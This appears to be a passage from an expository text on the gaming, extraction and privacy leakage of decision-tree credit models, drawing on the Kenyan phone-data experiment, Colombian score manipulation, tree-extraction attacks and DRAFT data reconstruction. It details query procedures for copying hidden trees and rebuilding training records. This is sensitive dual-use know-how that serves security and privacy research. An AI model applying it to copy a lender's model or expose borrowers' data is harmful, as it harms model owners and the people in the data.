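In the basic model, whether an applicant will repay is settled before she changes anything, so paying off a debt counts as gaming. A lender that relied on this model might tighten its limit against people who had become better borrowers. In later versions, an applicant's effort can change whether she repays as well as what her record shows.

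### Phone users in Kenya

To use such a model, a lender has to know how hard it is for people to change each behaviour. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured this in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The experiment imitated digital credit, in which lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them.

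The app recorded over 1,000 features of each person's calls, texts, movements and app use. In some weeks it paid participants a flat amount, which showed how they normally behaved. In others it offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. From the responses, Björkegren and colleagues estimated a cost c for each behaviour, assuming that a change of size d costs ½ × c × d². Someone who earns β for each unit of change then does best with a change of

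d = β / c

Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th.

These differences do much of the damage. If everybody could add the same ten calls, the owner of the rule could subtract ten calls' worth of points from everyone and lose nothing. When some people can add twenty and others none, a high score may only mean that somebody is good at gaming. The robust method therefore chooses a constant α and weights β to minimise the average of

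(y − α − β × (x + β/c))²

where y is the payment the person should get and x is her normal behaviour. An ordinary method leaves out β/c, the expected manipulation. The table shows the rules for guessing income, in US cents per action.

| Behaviour during the week | Cost c | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | not used |
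| Each text sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | not used | −0.121 |
| Each call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

Under the ordinary rule, the model predicts that a typical participant will send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035). The robust rule puts less weight on texts and keeps most of the weight on calls. Both kinds of rule used at most three features, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen.

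In the last weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners or intelligent people. The researchers randomly varied the kind of rule each participant faced and what she knew about it. Some knew only the goal, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that worked out their earnings. The next table shows the typical payment error, averaged over all the goals.

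| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Switching from a hidden ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one increased error by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points), but that figure includes the benefit of changing the method. Disclosure increased the robust rule's own error by 11%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported about 8% instead of 9.3%.

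The experiment may overstate how much an ordinary lender would lose by disclosing its rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an online appendix that they preferred goals for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, and that such goals tend to be easier to manipulate. The app also invited people to act like somebody else without penalty, and sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. Disclosure in the experiment could therefore lead only to gaming, whereas some of an ordinary lender's applicants would respond by paying off debts.

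The rules were also poor predictors to begin with, so people's responses could easily make them worse than no rule. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everybody the same amount would have increased the error on income by only about 1%. Disclosing the ordinary income rule increased that error by about 3.5%, although few participants faced that rule and the difference could be due to chance.

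Many companies deal with gaming by retraining their models on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with one easily gamed feature and two that were harder to change. The first rule had an error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining shifted weight away from the gamed feature and cut the error to about 1,500. People then stopped gaming that feature, so the next retraining shifted weight back to it, and the error returned to about 4,200. The cycle was still going after 1,000 rounds, while the robust rule had an error of about 7. They chose the simulation's settings to make gaming matter a great deal. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust method after about four rounds and then got worse again.

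### Colombia's poverty score

Participants in Kenya changed their own behaviour, but people who handle the records can also game a rule. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied a score that Colombia used to decide who was poor enough for social programmes. The score ran from 0 (poorest) to 100 and combined answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but local officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

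Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to these officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover examined the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, the number of people at each score showed no clear jump at the threshold of 47. From 1998 onwards, far more people scored just below the threshold than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

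A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor, but it wouldn't have caused a jump in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also calculated scores from national household surveys, where nobody gained from a low score, and found no jump in 1993, 1997 or 2003. They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers, and found about 415,000 suspicious individuals. Of these, 97% were below the threshold and 91% had been interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31.

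By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of 7% of the health and social security budget. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which fits the researchers' explanation that local politicians were buying votes. It was slightly smaller in places with more newspaper readers and community organisations, where cheating was probably riskier. The Colombian case is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when people who can edit the data, and have a reason to, are given the formula. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if every citizen had been able to check the scores.

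Households can manipulate scores too. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found many households bunched at a benefit threshold in Georgia and attributed this to manipulation by the households. Colombia's government kept the formula secret when it introduced a new questionnaire in 2003, but other researchers still found that individuals were manipulating their answers.

The lender could look for a similar crowd of applicants just under 40% debt, but that crowd would include people who had paid off debts. The lender would also have to check whether borrowers just under the limit default more often than they did before it published the tree. If they do, at least some of them are probably hiding debts.

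### When disclosure does harm

Governments and companies often say that people would game their decision rules if the rules were published. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think this is true much less often than claimed. Disclosure does harm only if the rule relies on features that are loosely connected to what the decision maker cares about, and if people can change those features and find it worthwhile. People must also understand the rule well enough to know what to change, and the changes must lead to worse decisions.

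Cofone and Strandburg borrow a distinction from economics between signals, which a person can influence, and indices, which she can't. Missed payments already in a credit bureau's file are an index for today's applicant, so she can't game a question about them even if she knows it is part of the rule. Debt is a signal because she can pay it off or hide it. A signal remains informative if it is easy to produce for people who have the quality in question and hard for everyone else. Paying off a debt of 1,200 is easier for someone with steady savings than for someone about to default, but hiding it may be equally easy for both.

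In the Kenyan study, participants who knew only the goal changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the comparisons, fewer than random guessing would produce. Those who saw the formula did so in 75%, though most of the individual changes were too small or too variable to be statistically significant.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that people can rarely falsify the data itself, because they usually have no part in recording it. The Colombian case shows that someone else may falsify it for them. A lender whose staff earn commission on each loan would have the same problem. Publishing the tree to applicants would make it little worse, since the staff probably know the cutoffs already.

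Even a decision maker with good reason to worry about gaming can disclose part of its rule. It can say what outcome the model predicts, because no applicant can change that. If a lender's model predicted profit instead of repayment, applicants might object, but they couldn't use the information to get a loan. The decision maker can also show an applicant the data it holds on her, so she can correct mistakes.

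A lender may find secrecy cheaper than better checks or features that are harder to fake, while applicants are harmed by mistakes they can't see or challenge. Cofone and Strandburg therefore warn that an institution may exaggerate the threat of gaming, or keep using a rule that is easy to game, to give itself a reason to avoid scrutiny.

### When secrecy backfires

Keeping a rule secret doesn't stop people from guessing it. A German campaign collected people's credit records to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. In a case that Björkegren and colleagues cite, a fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in one day.

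Ghalme and colleagues show that wrong guesses can also hurt the lender. Suppose the lender expects applicants to hide debts, sets its limit at 37.5%, and keeps that limit secret. Applicants conclude from their friends' results that the limit is 38%. The guess looks nearly perfect because few people have debts between 37.5% and 38%. But everyone with debts between 38% and 40% now hides just enough to get down to 38%, and the lender refuses them all. If it had published the limit, they would have gone down to 37.5% and received the loans it meant to give them. The half-point mistake loses the lender good borrowers with debts anywhere from 37.5% to 40%.

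Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

(error when people respond to their guess) − (error when people respond to the true rule)

"Strategic Classification in the Dark" proves that, under certain conditions, a lender makes more errors by keeping its rule secret than by publishing it. The paper reports that the increase can be quite large on a big set of loan requests. Secrecy there did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer results from which to guess the rule. Secrecy can also reduce errors, for example when the people who guess wrongly are mostly bad risks. The comparison assumes that the lender has already adjusted its rule for gaming. A lender that still used the 40% limit might gain from applicants' mistakes.

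In Kenya, even the robust rule was more accurate when hidden, with an error of $3.71, compared with $4.13 when disclosed. However, participants had little chance to learn the hidden rules. Challenges lasted a week, and the researchers never gave anyone a hidden rule for a goal after showing them the formula for that goal. A lender's applicants can compare results for years, so secrecy would probably help the lender less.

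### Short rules and long ones

Cofone and Strandburg expect rules with many features to be harder to game, because people struggle to understand them and have to coordinate many changes. The Kenyan cost model gives another reason, which holds even for someone who understands the rule perfectly. If she changes each behaviour by β/c, where β is the feature's weight and c is its cost, her score rises by the sum of β²/c across all features. With one feature that has a weight of 1 and a cost of 1, she gains 1 point. With ten features that each have a weight of 0.1 and the same cost, each change earns her 0.01, so she gains only 0.1 in total.

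As with the earlier fraud score, this advantage disappears if the short rule's feature is hard enough to change (here, ten times as hard as each of the others). The Kenyan experiment had no long rules to compare, but its robust rules were more accurate under disclosure than ordinary rules subject to the same limit of three features. An owner who wants a readable model can therefore benefit from choosing features and weights carefully. Dropping every feature that people can manipulate often throws away useful information. An owner may not need a large experiment to estimate how hard each feature is to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards, and the guesses were only loosely related to the measured difficulty (a correlation of 0.30). But in simulations, rules based on these guesses predicted income much better than ordinary rules did,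 and predicted intelligence about as well.

A short rule can also help the lender by showing people what would make them better borrowers. Say ten applicants are slightly over the debt limit, and six of them would repay a loan. After reading the tree, five of these six pay off enough debt to qualify, while one of the other four qualifies by hiding some. The lender now approves six people, of whom five will repay, and some of the five are safer borrowers than before. If it had instead raised its limit to let all ten in, only six would have repaid. In simulations in the 2020 version of the Kenyan paper, manipulation could likewise improve predictions when a willingness to make the change revealed something useful about a person.

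A long rule gives applicants less of this guidance. Someone who learns that 200 features each affected her score slightly has no obvious reason to pay off a particular debt. The loan tree gives her a reason, but she can also see from it how much debt to ask her brother to hide. The lender can make hiding debt harder by using her average debt over the past six months. Her brother would then have to carry the debt for much longer, while an applicant who has paid hers off for good only has to wait for her average to fall.

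## Whether a small model can be kept secret

A lender worried about hidden debts may decide not to publish the loan tree, so that applicants see only its decisions. Each decision still reveals a little about the tree, and someone who collects enough of them can rebuild it. Researchers judge such a copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. A copy with perfect fidelity is as useful to an attacker as the published tree, whether for finding the easiest way to evade it or for looking for the records of past borrowers.

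### Telling the leaves apart

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues developed the first practical method for copying trees exactly. They studied online services that sold predictions from a hidden model. Most returned a confidence value with each prediction, and in a tree this value often differs from leaf to leaf.

Suppose the lender's website shows each applicant an estimated risk of default, calculated from past borrowers in the same leaf. For the 1,000 borrowers used earlier, the estimates in the four leaves are 80%, 7%, 40% and 66%. An attacker enters one missed payment, debts at 45% of income and 18 months in the job, and gets 66%. When he changes the debt to zero, the estimate drops to 7%, so the tree must have a debt threshold between zero and 45%, which he finds by repeatedly halving the range. He does the same for the other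 features. Each new estimate means he has found another leaf, and he repeats the search from there until he finds no new leaves.

If the website shows only decisions, this method can miss a split. An applicant with a clean record, 30% debt and 36 months in the job gets the loan. With 100% debt, she would be in a different leaf but still get the loan, so the attacker sees "approve" both times and doesn't notice the split on debt.

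Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on trees from BigML, a service that let owners sell predictions. A credit tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries to copy exactly. BigML also accepted incomplete inputs. If a customer left a feature blank, the tree stopped at the first question about it, and the response included the feature's name. A version of the attack that used these responses needed only 1,150 queries and took about ten minutes, so anyone who wanted more than 1,150 predictions would save money by copying the tree. Another tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of prediction and confidence. The basic attack copied it with 92% fidelity on test cases, while the version with blanks copied it perfectly.

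They did not test trees that return only decisions. Hiding the risk figures would do little to keep the loan tree secret, though. Someone who guessed that it has one threshold for each of three features could find all three thresholds in about 19 applications: 7 for debt, 8 for time in the job (up to 20 years) and 4 for missed payments (up to ten). But that person could not be sure that the tree had no other rules.

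### One boundary per explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision, such as "you would have got the loan with debts at 40% of income". Lenders may give such explanations to meet a legal duty to explain refusals. The loan example reveals the 40% threshold directly, so an attacker doesn't have to search for it.

The Tree Reconstruction Attack, which Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, designed, uses these explanations to copy a tree exactly. It assumes that the service always returns the nearest input with a different decision, and that the attacker can restrict the search to any region he chooses. The attack has four steps:

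1. Start with a region that contains every possible input.
2. Submit the input at the centre of the region, and ask for the nearest input within the region that gets a different decision.
3. If there is one, the feature that changed shows the position of a boundary. Divide the region there and repeat the process in each part.
4. If there is none, every input in the region gets the same decision, so the region is a finished leaf.

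In Khouna and colleagues' example, two features each run from 0 to 1. The attacker submits the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and gets back the nearest input with a different decision, (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a boundary at 0.4 on the second feature. He divides the square there and submits the centre of the upper part, (0.5, 0.7). The nearest input in that part with a different decision reveals a boundary at 0.7 on the first feature. He continues until every part is a finished leaf. If he stops early, he still has a rough copy, because each unfinished part takes the decision of an input he has already seen there.

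The table shows the attack on the loan tree, assuming that missed payments run from 0 to 10 and time in the job from 0 to 240 months.

| Query | Region | Decision at the centre | Nearest different decision in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All applicants | Refuse | One missed payment instead of five |
| 2 | Two or more missed payments | Refuse | None |
| 3 | At most one missed payment | Approve | 23 months in the job instead of 120 |
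| 4 | At most one missed payment, 24 months or more | Approve | None |
| 5 | At most one missed payment, under 24 months | Refuse | Debt at 40% instead of 50% |
| 6 | As in query 5, debt at most 40% | Approve | None |
| 7 | As in query 5, debt above 40% | Refuse | None |

The copy checks the job before the debt, unlike the original, but its decision matches the original's for every applicant. The four answers of "none" also prove that the tree has no other rules, which the 19 bare decisions could not.

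### How the number of queries grows

Khouna and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of queries. If the tree has s_j different thresholds on feature j, these divide the input space into (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) cells. In the worst case, the attacker needs one query to confirm each cell and one for each cut, and dividing a space into N cells takes N − 1 cuts. Their formula therefore simplifies to

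2 × (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1

For a tree with one split on each of three features, this gives at most 2 × 8 − 1 = 15 queries. The loan tree needs only seven because some of its boundaries cross only part of the space. For example, debt makes no difference to anyone with two or more missed payments. With one split on each of 20 features, the bound is over two million. A model that uses few features therefore takes fewer queries to copy, at least in the worst case.

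The researchers tested the new attack on trees trained on data about income, rearrest, credit-card default, German loans and school performance. Some trees had a depth limit of between 4 and 10, and others had no limit. The attack always produced a perfect copy, usually with orders of magnitude fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with more than 40 features.

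They also compared the Tree Reconstruction Attack with two attacks that train an approximate copy on counterfactual explanations. In one of these, proposed in *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022), the attacker requests an explanation of each explanation, so that the training data contain pairs of points on opposite sides of a boundary. For any given number of queries, the Tree Reconstruction Attack produced a more faithful copy than either.

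It works on random forests too, because any forest makes the same decisions as some single tree. The table gives the average results for forests trained on the COMPAS data.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The two older attacks agreed with the forests on 98–100% of inputs after 3,000 queries. The researchers fixed the number of queries in advance, so fewer might have been enough. The COMPAS data have only five features, three of them yes/no, which limits how complicated a forest's decisions can be, however many nodes it has. The researchers did not test forests on the other datasets, and a forest trained on data with many features might be harder to copy.

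A lender that offers optimal explanations of a forest's decisions also does the hardest computation for anyone trying to evade the forest, because each explanation gives the minimal adversarial perturbation, which is the smallest change to the input that changes the decision.

### Explanations that give away less

Few real services would answer the queries this attack needs. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed explanation services rarely let a user restrict the search to a chosen region. A lender would also normally explain only refusals, but query 3 in the loan example requires the lender to say what would have made it refuse an applicant it approved.

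Three applicants who compare ordinary refusal letters can still learn all three thresholds of the loan tree, though not whether it has other rules. The lender tells the first, who has 43% debt and 10 months in her job, to reduce her debt to 40%. It tells the second, who has 70% debt and 22 months in the job, to wait until 24 months. It tells the third, who has 30% debt and three missed payments, that he would have qualified with one.

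The lender could give approximate explanations, which describe a change that works but may not be the smallest. The attacker then can't be sure where a boundary lies, or that a region contains no alternative just because the service found none, so a perfect copy is no longer guaranteed. But the attacker can still make a good copy. Khouna and colleagues found that the two older attacks usually worked better with approximate explanations than with optimal ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

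How the lender measures distance also affects how many explanations are needed to copy a scoring system, especially one with continuous features. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved that one optimal explanation can reveal an entire linear classifier if "nearest" means straight-line distance. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. If the nearest approval to (3, 1) is (4, 3), the changes are 1 and 2, so the second feature has twice the weight of the first and the threshold is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If the lender instead minimises the sum of the changes or the largest single change, p + 1 explanations are enough for p features. The proof does not cover yes/no features, which many scoring systems use.

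Some services add a safety margin to their advice, so that an applicant who follows it still qualifies if her figures worsen slightly. Otto and colleagues show that with such a margin the attacker needs about twice as many queries. If the lender advised debts of 38% instead of 40%, an attacker could find the true limit with two or three more applications, while honest applicants would have to pay off more debt than necessary. Random noise also harms honest applicants, because advice that is too lenient leads to a second refusal. If the lender avoids this by always drawing its advice from between 36% and 40%, an attacker who collects enough letters will soon find that the highest figure is close to 40%. Khouna and colleagues leave the effect of privacy protections on their attack to future work.

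Rate limits work better against attacks that need thousands of queries. With a limit of one application a month, a single attacker would need seven months to copy the loan tree, but seven accomplices could share the queries. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) proposes a monitor that warns a tree's owner of possible copying, even by several users working together. The monitor would have little to detect in seven ordinary-looking applications. Checking each application against a credit bureau's records may help more, since an attacker can then submit only figures that match a real person. An online calculator that accepts any figures removes this obstacle.

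Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and concluded that no defence works against all such attacks. A rate limit, for instance, doesn't stop an attacker from using explanations that other people have shared or leaked.

Refusing to give explanations doesn't prevent copying either. Magara and colleagues built an attack that uses only predictions and their probabilities. It searches between pairs of inputs with different predictions to find points near a boundary, then trains a copy on the results. The attacker must know the target's model type and have some similar data. With at most 1,000 queries, the attack copied a tree that chooses between 17 crops with 90% fidelity, but a tree that recognises the ten handwritten digits with only 50%.

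An earlier attack that used explanations from LIME, a popular tool, reached 78% and 43% on the same trees. LIME ranks the features that influenced a prediction and gives a range of values for each. Magara and colleagues found that the rankings gave no consistent advantage. The ranges did help, but attackers could usually derive equally useful ones from their own data, because by default LIME bases them on the distribution of the data, not on the model. Hiding that kind of explanation therefore protects a model much less than hiding exact counterfactuals.

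### Traces in protected hardware

A lender that rents computers from a cloud company may also want to hide its tree from that company. Some processors offer protected areas that encrypt a program's memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) showed that such an area can still leak a tree. The program branches according to the answer to each of the tree's questions, which leaves indirect traces (a side channel) in the processor's activity. Someone who controls the machine's operating system, or the software that runs its virtual machines, can use these traces to work out which branch an input took at each question.

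The sequence of turns lets the attacker tell when an input has reached a different leaf, even if the decision is the same. Tramèr and colleagues got this information from confidence values. Given the sequence of turns, Sander and colleagues' algorithm perfectly copied ten trees of 17 to 469 nodes, using 55 to 20,632 queries. Without confidence values, the 2016 attack copied only one of the ten perfectly. Sander and colleagues also demonstrated the complete attack on protected hardware from Intel and AMD, and found the weakness in three software libraries, though only under some settings. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes another hardware attack, which copies trees by causing faults while they run.

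The main remedy is to write the program so that it performs the same operations for every input. This can slow down a large model considerably, but the loan tree has only three questions, so the lender could evaluate all of them every time with almost no delay. The remedy doesn't stop anyone from copying the tree through its decisions and explanations.

### What secrecy is worth while it lasts

Even temporary secrecy might help if it makes attackers prepare for the wrong model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured this effect when the only secret was whether the owner had defended the model against altered inputs. They tested nine attacks on 181 neural networks that classify images. The attacker could not read or query the target model, so he developed his altered images on a substitute.

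Attacks usually worked best when the attacker's substitute model matched the target. On a set of small images, one of the strongest attacks made defended models misclassify 29% of images when the attacker used a defended substitute, but only 16% with an undefended one. An attacker who guesses wrongly whether the target is defended therefore does much less damage. But he may guess correctly without being told, since most owners who can defend a model will do so.

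To allow for this, Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice as a game. In the first version, the attacker and defender each choose without knowing the other's choice. In the second, the defender announces a choice and the attacker responds. The table shows the share of images misclassified under the same attack on ImageNet, a set of larger images.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
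| Undefended substitute | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended substitute | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended substitute and the error is 36.4%. If the defender keeps the choice secret and randomly uses an undefended model 22% of the time, the error is about 36.1% whichever substitute the attacker uses. Secrecy reduces the error by just 0.34 percentage points, and only if the defender varies the model.

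Disclosure increased the error in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, Fenaux and colleagues found that disclosure increased the error by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on the smaller images. In this game disclosure can never help the defender, because announcing a choice only removes the option of choosing at random.

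These figures concern the secrecy of a defence, not of a whole model, and they don't carry over to trees. Fenaux and colleagues leave out attackers who can read or query the model, arguing that owners usually guard its parameters and can limit queries. A lender with a four-leaf tree can't rely on either protection for long. It could imitate the random strategy by choosing between two near-optimal trees at random for each application, but it would then sometimes approve one applicant and refuse another with an identical record. Using a single tree and replacing it every few months would avoid such inconsistent decisions within each period, but an attacker could learn the new thresholds from the next few refusal letters.

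## What a released model reveals about its training data

Anyone who has the loan tree, whether the lender published it or somebody copied it, can search it for traces of the borrowers in its training data. The tree contains no names, but each leaf describes a group of past borrowers, and common software also stores in each leaf how many of them repaid and how many defaulted.

### What the counts give away

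Suppose a small branch of the lender trains the tree on eight borrowers and publishes it with these counts.

| Leaf | Repaid | Defaulted | Possible records | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments | 0 | 2 | 219,069 | 2% |
| At most one missed payment, debt at most 40% | 3 | 0 | 19,762 | 21% |
| At most one missed payment, debt above 40%, 24 months or more in job | 1 | 0 | 26,040 | 19% |
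| At most one missed payment, debt above 40%, under 24 months in job | 0 | 2 | 2,880 | 36% |

A colleague of one borrower knows that she was among the eight, that she repaid, and that her debts were above 40% of her income. Only the third leaf contains such a person, so he learns that she had at most one missed payment and at least 24 months in her job. Without the counts he couldn't be sure, because a tree can refuse people who would have repaid.

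The last two columns show how much an attacker learns about a borrower once he knows her leaf. If missed payments run from 0 to 10, debt from 0 to 100% in whole points, and time in the job from 0 to 240 months, there are 267,751 possible records, and only 2,880 of them fit the last leaf. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, measure uncertainty by the logarithm of the number of possible records. The share of uncertainty that remains about the whole training set is

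(sum over leaves of borrowers in the leaf × log2 of its possible records) / (all borrowers × log2 of all possible records)

For the eight borrowers this is about 80%, so the tree removes about 20%. The calculation treats every possible record as equally likely, so an attacker who knows that few people miss ten payments could infer more.

The training method also affects how much a model reveals. Ferry and colleagues compared optimal and greedy trees and rule lists on the COMPAS data and on census records of income. At any given accuracy, the optimal models always revealed less. Greedy algorithms tend to add unnecessary splits, which narrow down what the training records could be without improving the predictions much.

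### How much a small tree can hold

Hsu and colleagues proved that the information a tree carries about its training data grows at most in proportion to

(number of leaves) × log(number of features)

The theorem covers trees with yes/no features and measures mutual information, which is how much seeing the tree reduces uncertainty about the data on average. The proof counts the trees that the algorithm could have produced, because a tree can't carry more information than it takes to pick it out from all the others. With l leaves and d features, the number of trees is at most

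(number of shapes) × (2d)^(l − 1) × 2^l

A tree with l leaves has l − 1 questions. Each question tests one of d features and has two possible directions, and each leaf gives one of two decisions.

Suppose the lender considered 50 yes/no questions, such as whether debt is at most 40% of income. There are at most 80 million possible trees with four leaves, so specifying one takes at most about 26 bits. The records of 1,000 borrowers, with 50 answers and an outcome each, take up 51,000 bits. A tree with 100 leaves could carry up to about 945 bits, so a small tree can reveal less about the borrowers than a large one.

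The theorem assumes that the tree shows only decisions. Publishing the counts for 1,000 borrowers as well adds eight numbers between 0 and 1,000, which can carry up to 80 bits of information, three times as much as the tree itself.

A leak of only 26 bits can still harm a borrower, since one bit is enough to reveal whether she defaulted. The theorem limits the total leak but not how much of it can be about one person. If a leaf contains a single borrower, its decision normally reveals her outcome, even without the leaf's counts.

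Ferry and colleagues found that exposure was very uneven. On the census data, optimal rule lists with up to ten rules removed only about 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people, but more than 40% for the most exposed. People at the end of a long path are more exposed because they have met more conditions. A minimum leaf size prevents leaves with a single person but doesn't remove this unevenness, which appeared even though every rule in the experiment covered at least 1% of the training records.

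An attacker may only want to know whether somebody's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference and could reveal that she once had a loan. Hsu and colleagues cite a proof that the gap between a model's performance on its training cases and on new ones limits the attacker's success. Small models often have a small gap, but the gap too is an average over everyone in the data.

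### Rebuilding the data from a forest

Several trees trained on the same people reveal more than a single tree does, because an attacker can combine their counts. Suppose the branch publishes another tree with a leaf for borrowers who rent and have debts above 40% of income. If that leaf shows one repaid loan, the loan must belong to the woman in the third leaf of the first tree, so her colleague learns that she rents.

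Each count is usually consistent with several possible borrowers, so the attacker has to find a set of records that fits every tree at once. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, do this with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Their attack, DRAFT, needs the forest, its counts and the possible values of each feature. They proved that the problem is NP-complete, but the solver still solved most of the cases they tried.

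They trained random forests on samples of 100 records from COMPAS, the census data and a set of credit-card defaults, with 15 to 22 yes/no features. They then matched the rebuilt records to the real ones as closely as possible and measured the error as the share of yes/no values that were wrong. When every tree was trained on all 100 records, the error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. The attack took 100 to 200 seconds on average for forests of 100 trees with no depth limit.

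Random forests usually train each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement (bagging), so a tree may count one borrower twice and leave another out. With bagging, the attack recovered about 90–95% of the data. Ferry and colleagues then used the real data to make the best possible guess at which records had reached which leaves. Even the worst reconstruction consistent with that guess was much closer to perfect, so bagging protects people mainly by hiding who is in each tree's sample.

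DRAFT also works on larger datasets. From a forest trained without bagging, it rebuilt 1,500 COMPAS records without error in about two hours. It recovered less from shallow trees and small forests. For a numerical feature such as debt, the attack can find only the range between two thresholds, and the attacker needs outside information to identify the person in a rebuilt record.

### Switching to another good tree

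A lender may release several trees over time because fraudsters keep learning to beat them. The lender can replace a beaten loan tree with another from its Rashomon set, the trees that perform nearly as well as the best one. Accuracy on honest applications stays about the same, and there are usually many replacements. With only ten features and a depth limit of four, the set may contain more than 10^12 trees (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*).

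The switch only helps if the new tree disagrees with the old one about the fraudulent applications. Hsu and colleagues show that

|error of the new tree − error of the old tree| ≤ share of cases on which they disagree

where both errors and the disagreement are on the altered cases. In the earlier example, an attacker who could change one feature per person raised the loan list's error to 92%. A replacement that disagreed with the list on 5% of those altered records would still get at least 87% of them wrong.

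They tested this on six datasets, where the average size of the Rashomon set ranged from 100,000 to 1.5 million trees. They altered inputs to fool the best tree, then ran the other trees on the same inputs. Trees that differed more from the best tree on unaltered inputs generally made fewer errors on the altered ones. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on four of the datasets and weaker on the other two.

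The replacement is probably just as fragile once attackers have studied it. In a separate test on three datasets, the researchers attacked each tree individually by changing one yes/no feature per person. Accuracy dropped by at least 60 percentage points for all but one tree.

Attackers might also look for changes that fool all the released trees at once. Hsu and colleagues tried this on up to ten trees, and the attack did less damage to each tree as the number of trees grew. They stopped at ten because the search takes exponential time. A lender shouldn't rely too heavily on this result, because an applicant who hides enough debt could fool every tree that uses her debt figure.

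### Why disagreement leaks more

An attacker who has one tree learns little from a second that makes the same decisions. If the second tree instead tests years at the current address and approves different people, it gives the attacker new conditions that the training records must satisfy.

Hsu and colleagues describe this effect with an attacker who averages the predictions of m trees, picked at random from a Rashomon set of N. For a given kind of applicant, let p be the true chance of repayment in the training data, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the predictions across the whole set. The attacker's estimate of p is then off, on average, by at most

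√( (p − μ)² + σ²(N − m) / (m(N − 1)) )

If all the trees agree, σ² is zero and more trees don't improve the estimate. Suppose instead that p is 0.5 and half the trees in a very large set predict repayment. One tree is off by 0.5, while the average of 25 trees is typically off by about 0.1.

That information describes a type of borrower and doesn't necessarily reveal whether a particular person was in the data. Hsu and colleagues argue that the Rashomon set gives little help with membership inference, because changing one record out of n barely changes the set. If the lender raises the tolerance by 2/n, the new set includes every tree in the old one. That increase is 0.2 percentage points with 1,000 borrowers but 2 points with 100, which is as large as the entire tolerance in their reconstruction experiments. The argument therefore gives little assurance to people in small datasets.

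The experiments sampled 100 records from each of the six datasets and built Rashomon sets of trees at most five levels deep. The average set had between about 6,400 and 29,400 trees, depending on the dataset. The DRAFT attack received up to 200 of these trees, starting with the best one. On every dataset, it made fewer errors when the added trees were as different as possible from those already chosen than when they were as similar as possible to the best tree. A selection spread evenly across the set leaked even more.

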